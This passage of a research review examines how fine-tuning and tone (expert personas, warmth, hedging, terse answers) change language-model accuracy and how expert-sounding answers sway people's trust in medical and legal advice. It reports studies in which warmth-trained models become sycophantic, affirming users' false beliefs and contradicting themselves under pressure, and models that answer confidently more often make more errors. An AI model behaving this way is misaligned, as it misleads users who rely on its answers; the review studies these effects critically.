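| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |

Going from 50% to 100% cut the number of unsupported claims from about 6,500 to 2,500, but also removed more than a third of the supported ones. Going from 0% to 50% hardly changed the share of claims that were supported.

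The test with invented places left open whether training on unknown claims makes a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't, in addition to any interference. The refusals suggest that it does, because all three versions had the same number of refusals in their training data, but only the one trained purely on known claims refused often.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares ways of choosing training text for longer answers. One is to use Wikipedia. Another is to have the model write its own text and then remove doubtful claims, either by checking them against Wikipedia or with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is supported. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on definitions of medical terms:

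| Training text | Claims supported (%) | Claims per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.2 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia | 48.9 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Own text, claims removed at random | 41.2 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Own text, checked against Wikipedia | 57.9 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Own text, filtered by the probe | 65.1 | 9.2 | 17.5 |

The probe gave the highest factuality for all three models and all three subjects, even though the text it selected was less accurate than Wikipedia. Removing claims at random also helped, so writing less explains some of the gain, but only about 8 of the 32 points.

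The improvement came with a large loss of detail. By a rough calculation, the average answer went from 23 supported claims and 46 unsupported ones to 6 supported and 3 unsupported. Some of the "unsupported" claims may have been true but missing from the Wikipedia article, so the original model's accuracy was probably higher than 33.2%. A patient might well prefer the shorter answer, though a doctor who needs the missing details might not.

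Reinforcement learning can also target false claims, as Baichuan's medical training did. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), reinforcement learning lowered the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these shares by only 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

How often a model abstains depends on the reward used in training. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy but eliminated abstention, which led to high hallucination rates. With fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, models could start abstaining so often that they stopped improving. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can cut wrong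 answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

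## Training or prompting for tone alone

Some researchers have changed how a model writes while teaching it little or nothing, either through further training or with a line in the prompt. Their results help show how tone alone affects a model's accuracy and the ratings its answers get.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some concluded that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on public ChatGPT output, including about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users post their chats. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the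 answers from the best copies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests with answer keys, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The tests were MMLU, which covers general knowledge, Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, and a programming test. Training on more ChatGPT output didn't improve the scores, but using a larger base model did.

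One example closely resembles the invented methotrexate answer. The prompt is a question about how one reinforcement learning technique, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the copy both answer with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, but Gudibande and colleagues judged the copy's completely wrong.

The copies deserved some of the raters' approval, because they stayed on task while the untuned models often failed to follow instructions. Natural Questions answers are also scored by exact match, so a chatty answer could be marked wrong even if it contained the right fact. But the MMLU scores didn't rise either, so there is little sign that the copies had learned new facts.

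Narrower imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy on Natural Questions rose a lot and came close to ChatGPT's. MedGemma and Fin-R1 fit this pattern, since they also learned from a stronger model's answers to the kinds of questions they were later tested on. Training on a stronger model's output can therefore improve accuracy, but a model seems to pick up style much more easily than knowledge from a broad sample of the stronger model's conversations.

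### Telling a model that it is an expert

A prompt such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" contains no facts about cardiology. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions in six fields, including medicine, law and finance, with and without such prompts. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

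| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Detailed role picked to suit the question | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

The answers seemed more expert and were harder to read, but the judge didn't rate them any more accurate. This is partly a result of the design, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology. The accuracy score is also only a model's judgment, made without an answer key.

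Studies that use answer keys mostly find little benefit to accuracy, and sometimes harm. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), adding a persona didn't consistently improve accuracy on 2,410 factual questions across four families of models. Picking the best persona for each question afterwards would have raised accuracy significantly, but methods for picking it in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

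Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When prompted as a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, though there is only one.

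On MT-Bench, where a model grades open-ended answers out of 10, the long personas raised scores by 0.60 on science questions and 0.65 on information extraction, but lowered them by 0.65 on coding. Hu, Rostami and Thomason explain that the science persona leads the model to structure its answers more as the grader expects, without adding facts. A model grader can therefore reward register much as a human rater can.

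The largest of these comparisons with answer keys, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), had less negative results. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks with over 21,000 questions. Calling the model an expert helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks when the prompt named a focused specialty, such as ancient history instead of history. When the specialty was very narrow, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

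Giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, also lowered accuracy, by almost 30 points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result among several names or colours, so the typical effect is smaller. But if a favourite colour can change a score, a change of a few points from "You are an expert" is weak evidence that the model has drawn on any expertise.

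In medicine, giving a model a professional role can change its decisions without making it better informed. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) asked five medically trained models whether patients should stay at home, see a primary care doctor or seek emergency care. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency department patients with a suspected stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points on routine cases. The simplest explanation is that the role made the models more likely to choose emergency care, which is usually right for suspected strokes and usually wrong for routine cases.

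Prompting a model to be cautious or bold didn't consistently affect how often it chose emergency care. The largest HuatuoGPT model chose it slightly more often as a "cautious" emergency physician than as a "bold" one (72% against 69%), but MedGemma chose it more often as the bold one.

### Training a model to state its doubts

Developers can also train a model to sound less sure. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, taught GPT-4.1-mini to give a number for its confidence after each answer:

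1. Ask the model the same question several times and take its most common answer.
2. Calculate the share of its attempts that agree with that answer.
3. Convert this share into a confidence by checking how often answers with that level of agreement are right. If answers with 60% agreement are right 45% of the time, the confidence is 0.45.
4. Fine-tune the model to reply with its most common answer and this confidence.

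The model trains on its own answers even when they are wrong, so it has no opportunity to learn new facts. Accuracy changed by only 0.01, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The effect on calibration was much larger. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

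Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Across three test sets, the error fell by 0.57. On one of them, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The untrained model usually gave a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, so an error of 0.75 means it got most of those problems wrong while sounding almost certain.

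The training included no medical or legal benchmark, but calibration also improved on medical and legal questions, though by less. Learning to rate single answers didn't reliably help the model pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right, so the model may have learned something narrower than a general ability to predict when it will be right.

Like a model that only sounds more expert, a model trained this way makes as many mistakes as before, but it gives the reader some warning of where they are. However, the training covered only the confidence score attached to the answer, not how confident the prose sounds, so a model could still write a confident paragraph and put a score of 0.4 at the end.

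### Does a warm tone cause errors?

The most detailed argument about whether tone can damage accuracy concerns warmth, which is very different from expert register. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from 1,617 ShareGPT conversations in a warmer style. Their instructions, included in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every factual detail, add little length, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend.

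The researchers then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. On questions with no emotional content, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It rose by 8.6 points on MedQA, where the models had to answer in free text. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

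To check whether any fine-tuning would have done this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so the researchers concluded that warmth was probably responsible for the warm models' higher error rates.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They blame the mismatch between ShareGPT's rambling conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. Their control was to train on the original answers, with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters. Averaging their scores over the three models gives these results:

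| Test | Base (%) | Trained on original answers (%) | Trained on warm answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.3 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| MedQA | 64.3 | 59.3 | 59.0 |

Both kinds of training lowered scores by about 6 points on average, so warmth did no extra damage on these tests. This seriously challenges the original claim, at least for small models. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run their cold control on Llama 8B, the closest match to these models. Llama 8B was also the only one of their five models whose MMLU score fell noticeably after warmth training, so some of its errors may well have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from warmth.

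But the new tests could easily miss the harm that the first study found. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a warm model little room to soften a correction or humour the user. The warm models in the first study also scored about as well as the original models on multiple-choice questions, apart from Llama 8B, and made their extra errors in free-text answers.

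The cold control also has a weakness, because training a model to be direct might improve its accuracy and so hide damage from the fine-tuning. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train large models on the original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations, then test all of them in free text. Neither group did this.

Another result from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues partly supports each side. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that matched the test subjects, with every answer written warmly. The average drop in score on the three tests in the table was less than 1 point, although practice on similar questions probably helped. But scores on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Matching the tone to the task gave higher MASK scores than warmth in every case. Qwen3-8B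 scored 31% before training, 22% after training with warm answers and 51% after training with matched tone.

Warmth doesn't seem to erase facts, but it may well make a model less likely to state them when a user would rather hear something else. Prompting showed a similar pattern in one of the two models tested. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave its best score on that test. TriviaQA requires an exact match, though, so some of the drop may come from correct answers in chattier wording.

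### Short training answers make a model terse

Factual training can also push a model's register away from that of an expert consultation. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three small general models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, on 9,600 questions and answers drawn from either biomedical articles or engineering documents. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the models' own replies to general requests averaged about 340. The models learned new facts, but their other work suffered:

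| Test | Change (points) | Median words, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | −0.4 | – |

One prompt is to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. Before training, the model wrote 155 words, all in lowercase. After training, it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which isn't a letter and starts with a capital.

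Scores on the four tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores stayed within three points in every run. For MMLU, the researchers only compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model wrote nothing. The medical models showed the same contrast on exams, where they lost when they wrote freely but tied when they could give only a letter. On the reasoning test, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%.

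Only part of the loss is due to format, however. A model that has learned to reply in 42 words has little room to reason step by step, so its style can affect accuracy directly, even when its stored knowledge is intact.

To preserve instruction following, *InstructReplay* adapts the self-distillation that protected old facts, applying the penalty to the original model's own answers to 9,600 general instructions. Instruction following then fell by about 3 points, and the models learned as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers applied the penalty to the short factual answers instead, instruction following fell by 43 points.

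Keeping answers long is not enough to preserve accuracy. When the researchers replayed answers from the instruction dataset instead of the model's own, mathematics answers kept their length, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 under *InstructReplay*. These results come from small models after short training runs, and larger models may retain their original behavior better.

Training on specialist material therefore doesn't necessarily make a model sound like a specialist. The biomedical articles behind some of these questions were highly technical, but the training answers were only a sentence or so long, and the models' answers became curt. Training on the same facts written as consultants' letters would probably have produced long, assured answers. The form of the training answers sets the model's register, whether or not developers intend it.

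## How expert-sounding answers change users' trust

Experiments suggest that lay people and doctors often don't judge answers by their content alone, so an expert tone may affect how much they trust an answer. However, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to a domain fine-tuned model or its base model and compared the two groups' trust. The link from fine-tuning to trust is therefore an inference from separate evidence on how training changes a model's answers and on how people react to different kinds of answer.

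### Trust, preference and reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as believing that an answer is credible. Preference is a choice between answers, as when lawyers preferred Harvey's case law model to GPT-4 97% of the time. Reliance is behavior, such as acting on an answer. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), whether reliance is appropriate also depends on the accuracy of the advice and the user's task. Researchers therefore need to know which answers are right to measure appropriate reliance.

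Trust can change without a visible change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface (by 0.44 standard deviations), but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model. With so few participants, it could have missed a small change.

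The main experiments measured different things. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked people how trustworthy medical answers seemed. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked how confident people would feel acting on legal advice, which is a stated intention rather than actual reliance. Neither study scored people on whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

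Three other studies come closer to measuring appropriate reliance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) had people estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, then compared the estimates with whether the answers were right. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) recorded the answers people gave after seeing the model's, and so could count how often people repeated its mistakes.

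### Lay readers of medical and legal advice

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians then said whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), which put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. These average ratings come from the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024):

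| Rating | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (%) | 81 | 95 | 87 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They rated the high-accuracy answers 0.2 points higher on trust, which is a small gap if some of the other answers could harm a patient.

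The title probably overstates how mistaken these readers were. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Six other physicians rated all the answers without knowing the source, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers. Trusting GPT-3 as much as a HealthTap doctor may therefore have been reasonable on average, though trusting its worst answers was not.

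GPT-3 seems to have won more trust through clean, orderly prose than through technical vocabulary, and sounding expert doesn't explain its appeal here either. Its answers were about as long as the doctors' and no harder to read by a standard readability formula, yet people found them easier to understand. The doctors had typed quick forum replies, one of which contained the typos "iif" and "circulaiton".

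In the legal study, three UK lawyers and GPT-4o answered the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, and GPT-4o's answers were more technical. People rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. The 50 people who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74 (an effect of 0.55 standard deviations). In a repeat, 78 new people gave them 7.08 and 6.82 (0.37 standard deviations). Another 50 people, who did know the source, rated the two about equally.

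GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so length can't explain readers' preference for GPT-4o's answers. But GPT-4o's answers were harder to read, scoring 72 on the Lix difficulty scale against 57 for the lawyers'. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. This is only weak evidence that jargon raises trust, because the two sets of answers also differed in structure, legal content and how confident they sounded.

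The researchers didn't check the accuracy of the advice, and one of their examples suggests accuracy could have mattered. A user asks about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepts this citation and explains what the section prohibits. The lawyer assumes the ticket was issued under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something different, and also questions whether the driver was in a car. These doubts are useful to the client, but they make the lawyer sound less sure.

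### Length and expressions of doubt

Steyvers and several of his co-authors later trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. In this earlier work, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by the area under the curve (AUC):

$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}})$$

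AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence $c$ than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained much better information about likely mistakes than the explanations conveyed.

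Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and the certainty of their wording. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words, short ones had 34, and responses with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" had 9. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

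Wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped people estimate its accuracy better. The researchers simulated this by selecting suitable responses after the experiment, so they haven't shown that it works in live use. It also didn't help people answer the questions themselves, probably because they had no way to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, people agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overrode it they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model.

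Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI system, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The system was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, worded personally for one group and impersonally for the other. The researchers placed these expressions at random, so the doubt was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

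| Result (%) | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | AI, "It's not clear, but…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 |
| Correct overall | 74.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 |

When the system said "I'm not sure", people's overall accuracy rose by almost nine points, mostly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. The impersonal wording had a smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant. People with no AI did best, but only because the researchers had chosen questions that the AI got wrong half the time.

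Much of this would not have shown up in the questionnaires, because people rated the system almost as trustworthy when it expressed personal doubt (3.86 out of 5) as when it didn't (3.90), even though their behaviour changed. Their desire to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91. A company that trains its model on user approval could therefore end up removing the phrases that protect users. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models systematically fail to express uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

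Showing users a model's uncertainty does not always help them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often but apparently did not make them better at detecting errors.

### Citations, explanations and labels

Citations make an answer sound professional, but they also let readers check its claims. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people the same pair of answers twice, adding an explanation the second time. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only on factual or technical questions. People's trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

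*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found, in a 308-person experiment, that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is good evidence that citations can help readers avoid errors as well as impress them. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites work in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

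The difference may depend on whether people read the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on at least one link for only about a third of the answers. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Few people checking this way would catch an invented or irrelevant citation, so users could easily trust a legal model that has learned to cite statutes in the correct form, even when its citations are wrong.

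Labels seem to have less influence than the answer itself. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. The "doctor" label made people trust GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more, but had no significant effect on trust in its low-accuracy answers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but some carried an AI label. Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy whichever label it had.

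Neither experiment compares a "medical AI" label with a "general AI" label, the comparison a company selling a specialised model would care about. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) comes closest, by pairing every question with five labels for the AI's field. But its users are language models, so the results can't show how people would react.

### Does expertise protect?

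People who rate their own knowledge of a subject highly don't seem to judge answers about it much better than others do. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, their AUC for telling GPT-3.5's correct answers from its incorrect ones was 0.600, against 0.579 for the other participants, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Real expertise helps more, but not enough to make wrong advice safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

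| Experience | Suggestion right (%) | Suggestion wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost 37 points. The suggestion was only a category, with no prose, so doctors can follow a machine's mistake without any persuasive writing. According to the review, fluent, assured language plausibly makes this worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested that directly.

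Other studies report much smaller figures. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7%. But this percentage is out of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammogram results. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger.

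Spitzer and colleagues tested the presentation of a language model's advice. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

| Output | Average words | Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 63 | 5.0 | 25–31 |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short justifications | 209 | 2.5 | 63–80 |
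| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 12.2 | 30 |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The two long outputs had very different results, so the form of an answer can matter more than its length. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses still followed it most of the time, even though such a list resembles ordinary clinical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which discourages doctors from considering a sixth diagnosis.

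They also argue that step-by-step reasoning lets doctors find the flaws, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when both were right (90.8%), though they may simply have recognised the right diagnosis. GPT-4 also got a different set of cases wrong in each format, between four and seven of the 20, so the figures for wrong advice could partly reflect how plausible those particular mistakes were. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

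The format also affected specialists. On cases from their own subspecialty, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 13.0 points, while the ranked list made no significant difference. Radiologists in all the groups with AI found it about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown that one format led them to make more errors.

Doctors can trust AI too little as well as too much, because they also have biases against it. In the additional test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them as significantly less accurate and complete than the doctors' answers. Physicians who didn't know the source reported no such difference.

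### When more trust is the right response

If domain fine-tuning makes a model more accurate, users should trust it more. Trials suggest that many doctors currently make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either a language model plus their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

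*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial with a better result, in which doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. However, doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Doctors can also rely on AI too much and too little in the same study, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates.

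The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how accurate a model must be before access to it helps. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw answers without any doubt gained 10.6 points when the system was right and lost 31.7 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at any level of accuracy $p$, the gains and losses would balance when

$$10.6\,p = 31.7\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.75$$

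When half the answers begin with "I'm not sure", the break-even point falls to about 58%. These figures come from only eight questions, and today's leading models would probably answer far more than 75% of similar questions correctly. With a model that accurate, even lay users who trust it fairly uncritically can do better than they would by searching the web themselves.

Evidence from a specialist tool supports the same conclusion. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate with AI help in 0.6% of observations, and more often they improved. They adopted the AI's mistake in a way that met the researchers' strict definition of harm in only 0.2% of observations. The tool is not a language model, but the trial shows that heavy reliance does little damage when the advice is rarely wrong.

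A more accurate model can still leave users with more errors if the way it answers makes them less careful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the system was wrong, people who saw no expression of doubt answered 67.0% of questions incorrectly, compared with 52.2% in the group that sometimes saw "I'm not sure". At those rates, a model that stopped expressing doubt would need to make about 22% fewer mistakes for users to repeat no more of its errors than before. Some gains from domain fine-tuning are that large, but many in medicine are smaller.

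People may also ignore a correct answer if it sounds plain or hesitant. In the group that saw impersonal wording, people chose the correct answer 94.8% of the time when the system was right and expressed no doubt, but 83.1% of the time when it was right and began with a phrase such as "It's not clear". The lawyers in the study by Schneiders and colleagues may have lost some readers' confidence in the same way. If a base model gives correct but unimpressive answers, training it to write like a professional could help users even if it learned no new facts.

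### Applying these results to fine-tuned models

Almost all of these experiments with written answers used general models, such as GPT-3, GPT-4o and Copilot. These models already wrote well enough to win people's trust, so domain fine-tuning may add little to it. Fine-tuning could even reduce that trust, since training on short factual answers makes a model's answers terse. The experiments show that presentation can change trust and reliance, but not how much a particular medical or legal model would change them.

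Tone may also affect behaviour less than it affects ratings. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI was and how closely it tailored its advice to the user. In every condition, 38% to 44% of people changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to the AI, moving away from the experts' view. The advice seems to have mattered much more than its delivery, although a warm tone is not the same as an expert one.

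The study of models trained to imitate ChatGPT comes closest to connecting the two bodies of evidence, because raters approved of answers from models whose scores on factual tests hadn't improved. But the raters only compared answers and didn't rely on them. Doctors' adoption of OpenEvidence doesn't connect the evidence either, because OpenEvidence's training is secret and adoption figures don't show whether doctors reject its wrong answers.

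## How to measure accuracy and register separately

Researchers have already built most of the parts of an experiment that could separate better answers from better-sounding ones. The experiment should start with a matched pair of models that use the same tools and documents. Otherwise, a better search index could be mistaken for better medical knowledge, just as Harvey's harness accounted for part of Tenet's apparent lead over Kimi K3.

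Prompting models equally means searching equally thoroughly for a good prompt for each one, as Jeong and colleagues did. They reviewed nine groups of medical models and found that the developers of only two had even partly accounted for the effect of the prompt. Meditron's developers fine-tuned their model on one exam dataset and compared it with Clinical-Camel, which was only prompted, so Meditron had the advantage of training on that exam.

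A useful control is a third model, made by giving the same base model the same amount of training on ordinary questions and answers. If it improves as much as the specialist model, the gain came from practice at answering and not from the specialist material. A paired bootstrap can then test whether any remaining difference between the two models is larger than chance would explain.

### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

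Suppose a base model and its specialist answer the same 1,000 questions, and both may say that they don't know. The numbers are invented.

| | Base | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 660 |
| Wrong | 200 | 320 |
| Abstained | 200 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Error rate | 20% | 32% |
| Right among attempted answers | 75% | 67% |

Suppose a base model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, getting 600 right and 200 wrong, and the fine-tuned model answers 980, getting 660 right and 320 wrong. A company could truthfully advertise a six-point gain in accuracy, even though the fine-tuned model makes 60% more mistakes. That model may have learned nothing, because the base might also have got 60 more questions right if it had guessed instead of abstaining. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test with abstention forbidden, as El Hamdani and colleagues in effect did for SaulLM-7B. If the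 base then also gets 660 right, fine-tuning changed the model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge.

Which model is better overall depends on the cost of a mistake. With λ points off for each wrong answer, the two models tie when

$$600 - 200\lambda = 660 - 320\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

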